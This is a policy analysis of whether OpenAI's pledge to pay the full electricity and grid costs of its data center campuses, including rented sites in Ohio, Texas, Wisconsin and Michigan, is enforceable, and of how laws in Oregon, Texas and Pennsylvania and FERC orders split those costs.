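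Nobody has promised to compensate other customers if the plants are late or deliver too little power. OpenAI's assurance about ratepayers in the region appears in the passage on power lines and upgrades, so it may not cover higher capacity prices.

Cutting the campus's demand during a power shortage would help. In January, OpenAI planned to run its Stargate sites as "flexible loads," according to *OpenAI pledges to cover energy costs as Stargate project expands*. But the demand-cutting program the company announced in November covers only campuses it directly develops, and SB Energy is developing this one. If OpenAI agreed to cut the same share of demand in Ohio as in Georgia, that would free about 2,500 MW, more than a third of PJM's shortfall. OpenAI decides which computing jobs run and when, so it could make much of that cut even in a building that SB Energy operates.

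### What Nvidia guarantees

Nvidia's credit support has attracted the most attention of all the Ohio terms, but it protects SB Energy, not electricity customers. Nvidia promises SB Energy that the completed campus will be worth at least a set amount, an arrangement called a residual value guarantee, which is also used in car leases. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW, and Nvidia's payments are capped at $105 billion. Nvidia can extend its support to the rest of the campus but does not have to.

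The guarantee applies only if OpenAI fails to pay rent or becomes insolvent and defaults. SB Energy must then try to rent the site to someone else at the same price and, if that fails, to sell it. Nvidia owes only the remaining shortfall (Dina 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). For example, if the guaranteed value were $60 billion and the best available deal brought in $45 billion, Nvidia would pay SB Energy $15 billion.

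None of that money goes directly to AEP Ohio or its customers. It could still help them, because the guaranteed value includes power and transmission costs as well as building costs, and SB Energy is more likely to pay its own debts if it has been fully compensated. Nvidia may also take over the lease, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). That would be the best outcome of an OpenAI default for other electricity customers, because the campus would keep running and somebody would keep paying for its power.

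This arrangement has two problems. Nvidia can delay its decision for up to a year, and although it covers specified project costs during that time, the utility's bills arrive monthly. The guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, even though a company's rating can go from good to bad within five years.

OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia anything that Nvidia pays out. State of AI points out that this debt would come due only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent, when it would be least able to repay anyone. Nvidia bears most of that risk, but the timing also means that OpenAI's promise adds nothing to what ratepayers could collect. Ratepayers need collateral that AEP Ohio can draw on without waiting for a new tenant or a sale.

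### Wisconsin, Michigan and Texas

OpenAI's other partner sites differ in who supplies the power and in how much anybody has promised.

| Site | Owner or developer | Utility or market | Status | Promise on electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | AEP Ohio, in PJM | Lease signed, first 800 MW due in 2028 | SB Energy pays for grid upgrades and new lines |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage, with Oracle | We Energies | In development | Partners fund all the power infrastructure, through a dedicated rate |
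| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, with Oracle | DTE | Under construction | The project pays for a new battery |
| Abilene, Texas | Partners; Oracle's cloud runs the site | Texas market | Running | The January pledge for every Stargate site |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Texas market | Planned | SB Energy builds most of the power supply |

In Wisconsin, protection for households depends on a dedicated rate that We Energies proposed for very large customers. The project's partners are to underwrite 100 percent of the infrastructure investment, which sounds like the most complete of the promises, but Bisnow lists the utility's parent, WEC Energy Group, as one of those partners, along with Oracle and Vantage. A utility recovers its investments from its customers, so under ordinary cost allocation a good deal of the "100 percent" could come from households. The proposed rate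 would charge customers of 500 MW or more for the plants built to serve them, which would keep most of the cost off household bills for as long as the contract lasts.

In Michigan, DTE plans to serve the campus mostly from its existing power plants. That can benefit other customers, as in the first section's example with no new plants, where households saved $45 million a year. But the benefit lasts only while DTE has spare capacity. If demand grows elsewhere and DTE has to build new plants because the campus has used up that capacity, ordinary cost allocation would spread their cost across all customers, and a promise to pay for one battery would not cover it.

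The Abilene campus meets none of the Compact's conditions because it is already running, partners own it, and it operates on Oracle's cloud. It is one of OpenAI's most important sites, where the company trained GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's August letter to the governor of Texas does not clearly cover rented data centers either. The opening refers to "our projects," but the commitment covers only "OpenAI-developed projects." Read literally, that wording excludes the Milam County data center, which SB Energy is developing, and probably the one in Abilene.

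The Milam County plan does more for ratepayers than the letter does, because new supply limits the campus's effect on Texas power prices. But SB Energy would build only "most" of the supply, so the campus would buy the rest from the market. If SB Energy built 80 percent of what a 1,000 MW campus needed, the campus would compete with other customers for the remaining 200 MW, and for more whenever SB Energy's plants were out of service.

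### How much does OpenAI own?

OpenAI has not said how much of its planned capacity it will own, but its announcements allow a rough estimate. It had secured more than 10 GW in the United States by late April 2026, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls the company's approach "intentionally partner-centric." It then announced 3.2 GW in Georgia in July and about 8 GW in Ohio in August.

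Together, these total about 21 GW. If Georgia is the only campus that OpenAI will own, it will own about 15 percent of that capacity. The other 85 percent is rented or comes through cloud companies. The Ohio campus makes up 38 percent of the total.

The share that OpenAI owns depends on how it counts capacity. If the April figure already included Georgia, the total is 18 GW and OpenAI owns 18 percent of it. If Ohio counts as 10 GW, to include cooling and other power use as the Georgia figure presumably does, the share falls to about 14 percent. OpenAI did not break down the April figure by owner, and if it owns some of that capacity, each gigawatt would add about five percentage points to the share. The share would be lower if the total leaves out campuses that Microsoft builds for OpenAI.

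After these corrections, the Compact still probably covers less than a fifth of the US capacity that OpenAI has announced, and that share depends on OpenAI keeping the Georgia campus. The share could rise, since the promise applies to future campuses and OpenAI may own more of them. But leases last a long time. The Ohio lease runs for 20 years, and OpenAI signed it less than three months before publishing the Compact.

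### Do the local promises fill the gap?

OpenAI says the Compact adds to its earlier promises. The January pledge covered all Stargate sites, with a separate plan for each. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI presented the Compact as the next step after that pledge and its commitments in Georgia and Ohio. On this view, a rented campus still has its own promise, written for the local utility and grid.

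A commitment to pay for particular lines in Ohio is more specific than a national promise about "infrastructure." The site-by-site approach also puts the obligation on the company that deals with the utility. In Ohio that company is SB Energy, which can sign an agreement with AEP Ohio but would not be bound by a general promise from OpenAI.

The local promises vary too much to replace a common rule. The Ohio promise covers the cost of the lines, while the specific commitment in Michigan is a battery. The November clause requires financial assurances before major spending begins, but OpenAI's August statement on Ohio includes no equivalent for electricity customers. The closest equivalent is Nvidia's guarantee, which protects the landlord rather than those customers.

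OpenAI could add the missing terms to the Ohio Community Compact it is still working on. It would need to specify who pays for the power plants, commit to having them ready as each phase opens, and make sure AEP Ohio holds enough collateral. As a shareholder of SB Energy and the tenant of the whole campus, OpenAI is well placed to ask for all three, although it would have had more leverage before it signed the lease.

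Pike County officials have proposed terms that would cover both owners and tenants. The draft, published for comment on November 18, defines "the Company" as SB Energy together with its affiliates, project owners, tenants, operators and successors. OpenAI is named as the tenant, so the Company's obligations would also apply to OpenAI. The officials also want $120 million in early payments whether or not any building operates, much like a minimum bill. This money would go to schools and local governments and would not lower anyone's electricity bill, but OpenAI and SB Energy could use this definition of "the Company" in a promise about power.

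For future leases, OpenAI could agree to rent only from landlords who accept the Compact's energy terms. Those landlords might charge higher rent to cover the cost of collateral and new power plants. OpenAI would then be paying those costs through its rent, consistent with its position that data centers should pay them.

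## Who could hold OpenAI to its promise?

Pike County's draft would make OpenAI a party to a signed contract, but the Compact is only a published statement, which normally gives the public no right to sue. Enforcing a contract usually requires showing that both sides agreed to exchange something. OpenAI asked nothing of ratepayers in return for its promise, so a household whose bill rose because of a data center campus would probably lose a claim based on the Compact alone.

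Some public promises bind the company that makes them. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company had advertised £100 to anyone who used its flu remedy as directed and still caught the flu, and an English court made it pay a customer who did. The company had announced that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. It had also asked customers to do something specific, whereas OpenAI has not asked ratepayers to do anything.

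US courts can also enforce a one-sided promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. Towns and workers have tried this against large employers, with little success. In *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors* (1993), a Michigan trial judge ordered the company to keep making cars at a plant for which it had won tax breaks. An appeals court reversed the order because it found that GM's statements about future jobs were typical of companies seeking tax breaks and did not amount to a promise.

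OpenAI's "will pay" is firmer than GM's talk of jobs, but people could still disagree about what "full cost" means. A similar dispute arose in *Local 1330 v. U.S. Steel* (1980), in which steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, argued that the company had promised to keep two mills open as long as they were profitable. They lost largely because the court accepted the company's method of calculating profit, which differed from theirs.

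Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its promise therefore needs something stronger than the Compact.

| Instrument | Who can act | What counts as a breach | Remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff or power contract | The utility, supervised by the commission | An unpaid bill or missing collateral | Drawing on collateral, suing, cutting off power | Its terms may be weaker than the promise |
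| Signed local compact | Whoever signed it | Missing a commitment in the text | Damages or a court order | Vague terms, or nobody checks |
| Zoning or development agreement | The county or city | Violating a condition of approval | Fines or withheld permits | Local governments don't set electricity rates |
| Tax agreement | The local development authority | Missing a target in the agreement | Losing or repaying tax savings | The money doesn't go to ratepayers |
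| Consumer-protection law | Federal and state officials, sometimes consumers | A misleading statement | An order to stop, sometimes payments | Ratepayers may not count as OpenAI's customers |
| Securities law | Investors and federal officials | A false statement that matters to investors | Damages or penalties | Ratepayers receive nothing |

### Power contracts and tariffs

A utility can bill a customer under its tariff or contract without proving what OpenAI meant by "full cost." If the customer doesn't pay, the utility can draw on the collateral and eventually cut off the power. The commission regulates the utility rather than OpenAI, but it can order the utility to follow its tariff, and in some cases it can refuse to let the utility charge other customers for what it failed to collect.

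Georgia Power can enforce only what is in the contract. If the Georgia campus raised fuel costs and OpenAI broke its July promise about residents' rates, the utility would have no claim against OpenAI unless the contract included that promise.

The utility may also be reluctant to enforce the contract. It profits from building for large customers, so it might quietly renegotiate rather than lose one. Public contract terms would let consumer advocates complain to the commission if the utility stopped collecting what it was owed.

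### Local compacts

OpenAI wrote in July that a Georgia Community Compact would "memorialize" its commitments and include clear accountability measures. It said much the same about the Ohio Community Compact in August. OpenAI named no signatories in either announcement and did not say whether residents could sue. Deutscher describes the local compacts as documents that OpenAI will publish, followed by annual updates and a local contact for residents' questions. Such a document could make the promise more precise, but unless another party signs it, it would be about as hard to enforce as the national pledge.

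A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises things such as jobs, parks or affordable housing, and local groups typically agree to support the project or stop opposing it. That exchange makes the contract enforceable. The best-known success is the 2001 agreement for the entertainment district around the Staples Center in Los Angeles. The developer promised a coalition of local groups money for parks, local hiring and affordable housing, and delivered much of it.

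The 2005 agreement for Atlantic Yards, a large development in Brooklyn, went worse. The developer was supposed to pay for an independent monitor but never hired one. Several of the groups that had signed the agreement could have gone to court to enforce it, but they received money from the developer, which gave them a reason not to.

This could also be a problem in Georgia, where OpenAI has promised $80 million in community benefits and groups that hope for a share may hesitate to challenge the company. Ratepayers also live far beyond the county, and no local group represents all of them. A compact could solve this by giving the right to sue to a statewide consumer advocate, since individual households would rarely hire a lawyer over $2 a month.

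Residents could not automatically enforce a compact between OpenAI and a county. Courts generally let an outsider sue over a contract only if the parties clearly meant to benefit that person, and they are often stricter when one party is a government. The compact would have to state explicitly that residents can sue. It should also name OpenAI itself, because a local affiliate may have few assets.

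Communities have the most influence before they approve a project. In Sangamon County, Illinois, the developer CyrusOne gave a trade union a commitment letter for a labor agreement. Illinois Times reported that the agreement was still unsigned more than three months after the county board approved the zoning, though the union was confident it would be signed. In Pike County, the building trades unions already have a signed memorandum with the campus, but ratepayers do not have one.

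OpenAI has put public commitments into a signed document before, when it needed something in return. In October 2025, it signed the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which set conditions for the state not to object to the company's restructuring. Almost a year later, the critics' group Not For Private Gain (2026) tried to assess whether OpenAI was complying with its restructuring agreements. It saw early signs of weak oversight by OpenAI's nonprofit, but much of the information it needed was not public. The attorney general may know more, but outsiders also need access to information to check whether OpenAI is keeping a signed commitment.

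### Zoning

A county can attach conditions to a permit and withhold the next permit if a developer ignores them. Effingham County gave up much of this power over OpenAI's campus because its rules already allowed data centers on the site, so the project needed no public zoning review. Van Brimmer reports that this let officials make the deal in private. In November, the county considered requiring such reviews for future data centers, with a vote to follow in December.

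The county still had some influence through its review of the site plan. Commissioners pressed OpenAI to go beyond the design standards, and the company extended a 20-foot-high berm and a strip of vegetation meant to dampen noise. OpenAI must pass one more review, of a detailed development plan, before it breaks ground. The county could perhaps ask for proof that OpenAI has posted collateral with Georgia Power, but it has no authority over electricity rates and couldn't decide how the utility divides its costs.

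Residents can challenge a county's decisions in court, but doing so does not enforce OpenAI's promise. In September, three residents argued in a lawsuit that Effingham County had skipped a required public hearing before allowing data centers in industrial areas. The county is the only defendant, according to Lee (2026). Effingham Herald's *Effingham County residents sue over data center zoning change* (2026) adds that the suit does not ask the court to stop the project.

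Opponents of Project Jupiter, an OpenAI-backed development in New Mexico, likewise sued the county to overturn its approval of the funding, according to Courthouse News. Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a law firm's survey of environmental and land-use disputes over data centers, found that much of the litigation was still pending. A successful lawsuit could delay or stop a campus, which gives the developer a reason to bargain. But winning a case about a missed hearing would not require OpenAI to pay for a power line if the campus went ahead.

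### Tax breaks that a county can take back

OpenAI's affiliate Octans GA signed a memorandum with Effingham County's development authority in July. The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) reports that the memorandum commits the company to investing $4 billion and creating 80 jobs in each of five phases. In return, the company pays half the normal property tax on its buildings and equipment for 15 years. The memorandum does not include the promised $80 million in community benefits, which makes that promise hard to enforce. OpenAI has since committed $4.8 million of the money to free school meals, according to Sataua.

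The authority expected about $870 million in revenue over the 15 years. If nearly all of that comes from taxes at half the normal rate, the discount is also worth about $870 million to OpenAI. The authority could take that discount away if the agreement allows it. The Current GA's account mentions no repayment clause. Other Georgia authorities have written detailed targets into such deals. For example, the Stephens County Development Authority's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) includes rules for measuring a company's jobs and investment, and a standard form for its annual report.

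An authority could add a target for electricity costs and, for example, suspend the tax discount for any year in which OpenAI did not prove that it had paid the full cost of its power, as defined in the agreement. County Manager Tim Callanan expects OpenAI to pay the county and its schools a combined $66 million in 2032 (Jarrett, 2026, *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes*). Because that is half the normal rate, losing the discount that year would cost OpenAI about another $66 million.

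That may not be enough. In the earlier example with expensive new capacity, a 3,200 MW campus left other customers paying $242 million a year. A company that cared only about money would accept the $66 million penalty instead of covering that cost. The penalty would also go to the county, and most of the people with higher electricity bills live elsewhere.

Officials often settle for less than the full amount too. General Motors received about $60 million in Ohio tax credits tied to its Lordstown plant, then closed it in 2019, years earlier than agreed. Ohio made the company repay $28 million and invest $12 million in the area.

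Effingham County may find it particularly hard to be strict with OpenAI. Its largest taxpayer in 2025, Georgia Power, paid $7 million in property tax, less than a ninth of what OpenAI is due to pay in 2032. Local governments are already using money connected with the project to lower residents' taxes, as Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026) describes. Once a school budget depends on OpenAI, few officials will want to risk the payments to protect people in other counties from higher electricity bills.

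### Could a broken promise be illegal advertising?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A promise about the future can be deceptive if the company never intended to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it. Breaking a promise because costs were higher than expected is usually not enough to make it deceptive.

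In 2024, New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meat company JBS over its pledge to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040, arguing that it had no workable plan to meet it. JBS settled in 2025 for $1.1 million. The case suggests that a company can face legal trouble over a pledge years before its deadline, though a settlement sets no precedent and the amount was tiny for a company the size of JBS.

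JBS's customers may care about the climate, but it would be harder to show that people subscribe to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI pays for power lines. Most people affected by OpenAI's electricity costs are utility customers rather than ChatGPT subscribers. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) offers a way around part of this problem. California's highest court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about conditions in its factories, even though they were not ordinary advertisements. Nike settled for $1.5 million. But California voters later limited such private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the challenged practice, so the state's attorney general can now sue more easily than most residents.

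OpenAI's July statement on Georgia seems more exposed to a deception claim than the Compact. The company wrote that under the state's rules, the costs of serving the campus "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers." That statement describes how the rules already work, so an attorney general could ask OpenAI for its basis before anyone's bill rises. OpenAI could cite Georgia's minimum bill, and the attorney general could reply that it has gaps on fuel costs and construction overruns. OpenAI's interpretation may well be reasonable enough to defeat the claim, even if it proves too optimistic.

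The FTC's remedies are also limited. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, it has had much less power to obtain refunds in a first case. It can order a company to stop making a claim and seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order on privacy. A first order against OpenAI might only lead the company to word its claims more carefully, which would not lower electricity bills.

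### Investors

Securities law prohibits false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. It already covers OpenAI's private share sales and would become stricter if the company sold shares to the public. Investors could then sue over a false statement in the offering document without proving that OpenAI meant to deceive them. The legal protection that many companies have for forecasts does not apply to initial public offerings.

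This would help ratepayers mainly by forcing disclosure. OpenAI might have to describe large power contracts, guarantees and exit fees that it now keeps secret. But at the minimum charge used earlier, $12 million a month per 1,000 MW, OpenAI would owe about 1 percent of its current revenue for the Georgia campus, so it might decide that the details don't matter enough to investors to disclose. The possible exit fee of $4.6 billion would be harder to leave out.

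Shareholders also have different interests from ratepayers. If OpenAI quietly paid less than its full share of a power line, shareholders would save money at first. They would have a case only if the broken promise later hurt the share price, for example because other towns refused to approve data centers, and any damages would go to shareholders rather than ratepayers.

OpenAI's for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

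### What an outsider would need to see

An outsider checking OpenAI's promise would have to compare what the company paid with what the campus cost the electricity system. No single document shows both.

| Document | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Power contract without redactions | The minimum bill, exit terms and guarantor | Whether the minimum bill covers the real cost |
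| Cost-of-service study | The cost assigned to the campus or its customer class | Whether the method of dividing costs is fair |
| Invoices for grid upgrades | What OpenAI paid, and when | Whether the utility later refunded part of it |
| Collateral filings | The amount, form and expiry date of the guarantee | Whether it would cover the unpaid cost |

The invoices also have to match the utility's own accounts. Suppose an upgrade costs $60 million and an invoice shows that OpenAI paid $40 million. If the utility's rate base increased by $20 million, other customers are helping to pay for the rest. If it increased by the full $60 million, those customers are paying for equipment that OpenAI has already partly paid for. For a shared line, checking this also requires engineering studies to determine which parts the campus made necessary.

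The electricity-use figures OpenAI has promised could give residents early warning that the company might shrink or leave. A 1,000 MW campus running at an average of 80 percent of capacity uses about 7 million megawatt-hours a year. If OpenAI reported only 3.5 million for a finished campus that size, residents would learn that it was using less than half the power reserved for it. But the figures leave out what OpenAI paid, and a yearly total would not show how much power the campus drew at the utility's busiest hour or whether it cut its use when the grid was short.

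In its August letter to the governor of Texas, OpenAI (2026) offered to provide information on electricity use, infrastructure investments and public incentives. That information would be more useful if it separated OpenAI's spending from that of its partners and the utility. The annual report planned for Ohio covers energy use but not the cost of power or who paid for upgrades.

The independent audit that OpenAI promised for Georgia could reveal much more, because the auditor could read the secret contract. The audit's value depends on what OpenAI asks the auditor to check. Confirming that OpenAI had paid every invoice from Georgia Power would show only that it had met the narrowest reading of "full cost." To check the promise that residents' rates would not rise, the auditor would have to estimate what Georgia Power would have built and charged without the campus. Few accounting firms could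 do that without specialists in utility rates, and they would need data from both Georgia Power and OpenAI.

OpenAI could make the audit more convincing by letting the commission's staff or a consumer group help choose the auditor and define "full cost" before the work begins. The published report should include the method and total amounts, even if some contract terms stay secret. OpenAI has not announced who will choose the auditor or whether the audit will cover Georgia Power's costs.

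For now, residents must rely mostly on public-records laws. Through 12 records requests, The Current GA obtained more than 150 pages on the Georgia deal, including the tax agreement but not the power contract. The energy supply section was blank on the form that started the state's review of the project, according to The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026). Callanan said the county could fill it in only after hearing back from the state, but forms filed that week for data centers in two other Georgia counties contained much more detail.

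### Do voluntary promises keep regulation away?

Critics of voluntary pledges argue that companies use them to head off regulation. A company that has promised to pay can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary, then interpret the promise narrowly once the legislators lose interest. The timing of the Compact gives this suspicion some support, because voters had just voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Ballotpedia figures that Sataua cites.

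OpenAI replies that it wants binding rules for everyone, as it proposed in its Blueprint. This is a good answer to the charge that it opposes all regulation, but a company can also support a law in order to shape it. If a state copied the phrase "full cost" without defining it, OpenAI would get credit for supporting a binding rule while the argument over whether it means average or incremental cost continued. OpenAI's position when a commission proposes an expensive definition will be better evidence of its intentions.

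OpenAI also argues that it has a practical reason to keep its promise. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) that companies will get approvals only "if you're actually doing right by these communities." Finance chief Sarah Friar said in October that residents' trust would depend on whether OpenAI follows through, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI CFO* (2026). A company that wants to build many more campuses does have this incentive, but it is strongest for visible promises such as school meals and noise barriers. A cost spread over millions of electricity bills is much easier to miss, and a town deciding on the next campus may never hear about it.

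OpenAI could answer its critics without waiting for new laws. It could sign the Georgia compact itself, give a consumer advocate the right to enforce it, and ask Georgia Power to release the main terms of the power contract. OpenAI's competitors would not have to do the same, but each of these steps would be a small burden if the company already intends to pay the full cost.

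## Which laws would make every developer pay?

OpenAI could take those steps alone, but other companies could still promise less. A law could bind every developer, including the landlords OpenAI rents from, and the Blueprint asks governments for such rules. But no single regulator can write a law that covers the "full cost," because authority over electricity is split among three levels of government.

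### Who decides what

| Authority | What it controls | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| State utility commission | Retail prices, contracts and the division of costs among customers | Change regional market prices or another state's rates |
| FERC | Interstate transmission charges and wholesale markets | Decide how much of those charges households pay |
| County or city | Land use, building permits and some tax breaks | Set electricity rates for a private utility |

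The campus that OpenAI will rent in Pike County, Ohio, needs decisions from county, state and federal authorities. The county controls the land, Ohio's utility commission approves AEP Ohio's data center tariff, and FERC oversees both the region's transmission charges and PJM's capacity auction. If the campus raises the capacity price, households in New Jersey will pay more, and neither Ohio's commission nor New Jersey's can prevent it. FERC could change the auction, but it couldn't stop Ohio's commission from making households pay for a power line that only the campus needed.

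Kansas requires large customers to make minimum payments toward transmission, which protects households in the state from much of the cost. But its commission warned FERC that the rule can't help if a regional grid operator plans lines for data centers in several states and those data centers never open. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, cites that warning and also acknowledges that states, not FERC, decide how to collect federally approved costs from retail customers.

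### Oregon's POWER Act

The Oregon legislature passed the POWER Act in 2025. It covers data centers and cryptocurrency operations that can use more than 20 MW. The state commission must put them in their own customer class, with prices that reflect the cost of serving that class. These customers must also sign contracts of at least ten years and pay a minimum amount based on the electricity they expect to use.

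For the customers it covers, the Act would make much of the Compact's energy clause compulsory, whether a company owns its building or rents it. The commission would choose between average and incremental cost, so that choice would be argued in a public rate case instead of depending on a company's wording. The minimum payments would provide some of the same protection as OpenAI's financial assurances. But in the earlier example of a $1 billion plant that takes 30 years to pay off, $667 million would still be unpaid when a ten-year contract ended.

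The Act applies only to for-profit utilities. Google's data centers in The Dalles buy power from a public utility district, and many of Amazon's in eastern Oregon buy it from a cooperative, so the Act doesn't cover some of the state's largest electricity users.

A statute like this doesn't change anyone's electricity bill until the commission applies it to each utility's rates. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit, said in March 2026 that many states had adopted safeguards for large customers but had not yet taken the harder step of dividing costs. Without that step, she said, other customers' rates could still rise (Utility Dive, *Trendline on Data Centers and the US Grid*).

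### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas's Senate Bill 6, also passed in 2025, focuses instead on how large customers, mainly those of 75 MW or more, connect to the grid. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site, prove a financial commitment, and disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state. It must also contribute to the cost of its connection. Large customers that connect after 2025 must be able to cut their electricity use in a grid emergency.

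The Texas law requires developers to provide financial assurances similar to OpenAI's and to pay for some of the infrastructure that OpenAI has promised to fund. It doesn't regulate the price of power, which most of Texas leaves to a competitive market, so a data center can meet every requirement and still make electricity more expensive for its neighbors. OpenAI's August letter to the governor doesn't cover that increase either.

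Texas also divides the cost of its shared transmission lines among customers based on their demand at four summer peaks. If a 1,000 MW campus cut its use to 100 MW during those peaks, it would count as a 100 MW customer for the whole year. The law requires the state commission to review this method by the end of 2026, and that review could affect households more than the study fee.

The new requirements have not yet produced a believable list of projects. In August 2026, companies were asking to connect about 474 GW in Texas, more than five times the highest demand ever recorded by the state's main grid operator, ERCOT. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of it. Utility Dive reports that experts consider much of the total speculative or duplicated. A $100,000 fee is unlikely to deter such requests, since it comes to only $100 per megawatt for a 1,000 MW campus. However, ERCOT had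 not finished its first round of studies under the new process, so the list isn't a complete test of the law.

### Pennsylvania's faster permits

Pennsylvania's main measure of 2026 is an executive order, not a statute, so a later governor could cancel it. On August 18, Governor Josh Shapiro offered faster state permits to data centers above 25 MW whose developers sign a binding agreement to follow the state's standards. Developers that don't sign must get all their local permits before the state will consider their applications.

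The standards come closer to the widest reading of "full cost" than Oregon's or Texas's law does. A developer must pay "all costs caused in whole or in part" by its project, including energy, transmission and network upgrades. Its power must come from new plants in the same part of the PJM region. If those plants opened in time, they would limit the project's effect on the capacity price. From January 1, at least 10 percent of the supply must be firm clean power, and that minimum rises to 32 percent by 2035.

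The words "in part" close a loophole for shared upgrades. In the earlier example, three campuses together needed a $60 million upgrade, but each campus's developer could claim an incremental cost of zero because the other two campuses would have needed it anyway. Under Pennsylvania's wording, each campus caused the upgrade in part, so its developer would have to pay. Read literally, though, the wording would make each developer pay the full $60 million, so the state still needs a rule for dividing the cost.

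If OpenAI built in Pennsylvania and signed, its promises to pay for electricity and infrastructure would become enforceable and would clearly cover power plants. The order also bars state agencies from making confidential agreements with data center developers, which overlaps with the Compact's promise on nondisclosure agreements. But a developer can decline to sign and wait longer for its permits, and the order can't set electricity rates, which the state commission still sets.

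Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition warned Pennsylvania against changing the rules midway for companies that had already invested. The utility PPL alone has service agreements with potential data centers totaling 20.7 GW in the state, and it is unclear how the order applies to those agreements. Lawmakers could answer such questions in a statute, which may be easier to pass from January because Democrats won the state Senate in November.

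### FERC's orders on connecting data centers

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for large customers. It suggested defining large customers as new sites of at least 50 MW that connect at high voltage. It preliminarily found that PJM's existing rules appeared unjust, partly because other customers could have to pay for lines built for data centers that never arrive.

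FERC's proposed remedy is a cost recovery agreement, which would require the customer requesting service to make a minimum contribution based on the megawatts it asked for, and to provide collateral for that contribution. Suppose a transmission company builds upgrades costing $20 million a year for a planned 1,000 MW campus that never opens. Without an agreement, the company would recover the $20 million a year from its other customers.

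That customer is often the local utility rather than the data center. In those cases, FERC's remedy would protect people served by neighboring utilities, but the local utility's own households would still need a state tariff or contract to pass the debt on to the developer. State and federal rules therefore work much better together than alone.

FERC also said it did not intend to change how regions divide the cost of upgrades, so other customers can still pay part of the cost of the lines the campus needed, even if it opens at full size. The agreements would make something like the Compact's financial assurances mandatory for transmission, but not its promise to pay the full cost.

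The orders also leave out several of OpenAI's most important sites.

| OpenAI site | Regional grid | Do the June orders apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Effingham County, Georgia | None | No |
| Pike County, Ohio | PJM | Yes |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Saline Township, Michigan | MISO | Yes |
| Abilene and Milam County, Texas | ERCOT | No, because FERC doesn't regulate its rates |

The Georgia campus, the most likely to fall under the Compact, is in a region without this kind of grid operator. About a third of Americans live in such regions. FERC has only encouraged utilities there to propose their own rules. Former FERC commissioner Allison Clements criticized the agency for leaving those residents without the same protections.

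All six grid operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, and FERC has not yet ruled on them. *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors, describes the main terms. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, wants a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee and would make customers pay for upgrades even if they never build the data center. SPP, which runs the grid in the central plains, would cap the region's share of upgrade costs at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The cap is $25 million for any site above 50 MW, so if such a site needed a $60 million upgrade, its owner would presumably have to pay the other $35 million.

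PJM's proposal would let large customers connect faster if they can cut their electricity use within five minutes of being told to. A customer that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. OpenAI has announced similar voluntary cuts but has not published a penalty for failing to make them.

Another PJM filing would require data centers to stay connected during brief disturbances. On July 22, data centers in northern Virginia drawing about 3,800 MW dropped off the grid at once after a fault on a single power line. Preventing these sudden drops is easier than deciding who should pay for the standby plants that respond to them.

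Companies that agree in principle to pay these costs still dispute the details. Microsoft, which signed the White House pledge, objected at FERC to agreements for its Wisconsin campus. The local utility, We Energies, and an affiliate that owns the transmission lines had negotiated the terms without Microsoft. Microsoft argued that large customers could pay twice for the same equipment, and that nothing in one agreement would stop the utility's ordinary customers from paying as well. Wisconsin's commission called the agreements an improvement but said they needed more work. The outcome could also affect OpenAI, because We Energies serves the Port Washington site that OpenAI's partners are building.

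FERC has been less willing to let grid operators turn data centers away. According to RTO Insider, FERC denied a complaint by PJM's market monitor that sought to establish PJM's authority to reject large customers. The monitor wanted them to wait until enough power plants and lines were ready. In October, FERC also rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that lack matching new generation. For now, new data centers in the region can still add to a shortage that everyone pays for.

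### Data centers beside power plants

A data center next to a power plant can take electricity directly from the plant and draw little from the grid. Its owner may then owe little for transmission, even though the data center might need the grid whenever the plant breaks down.

In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules for these arrangements were unclear and unfair. It ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service, including one for customers waiting for upgrades and others that limit how much power a customer may draw. For example, a 1,000 MW campus with its own power plant could reserve only 100 MW from the grid. FERC reasoned that if such a campus had to buy full service, PJM might build expensive lines that nobody needed.

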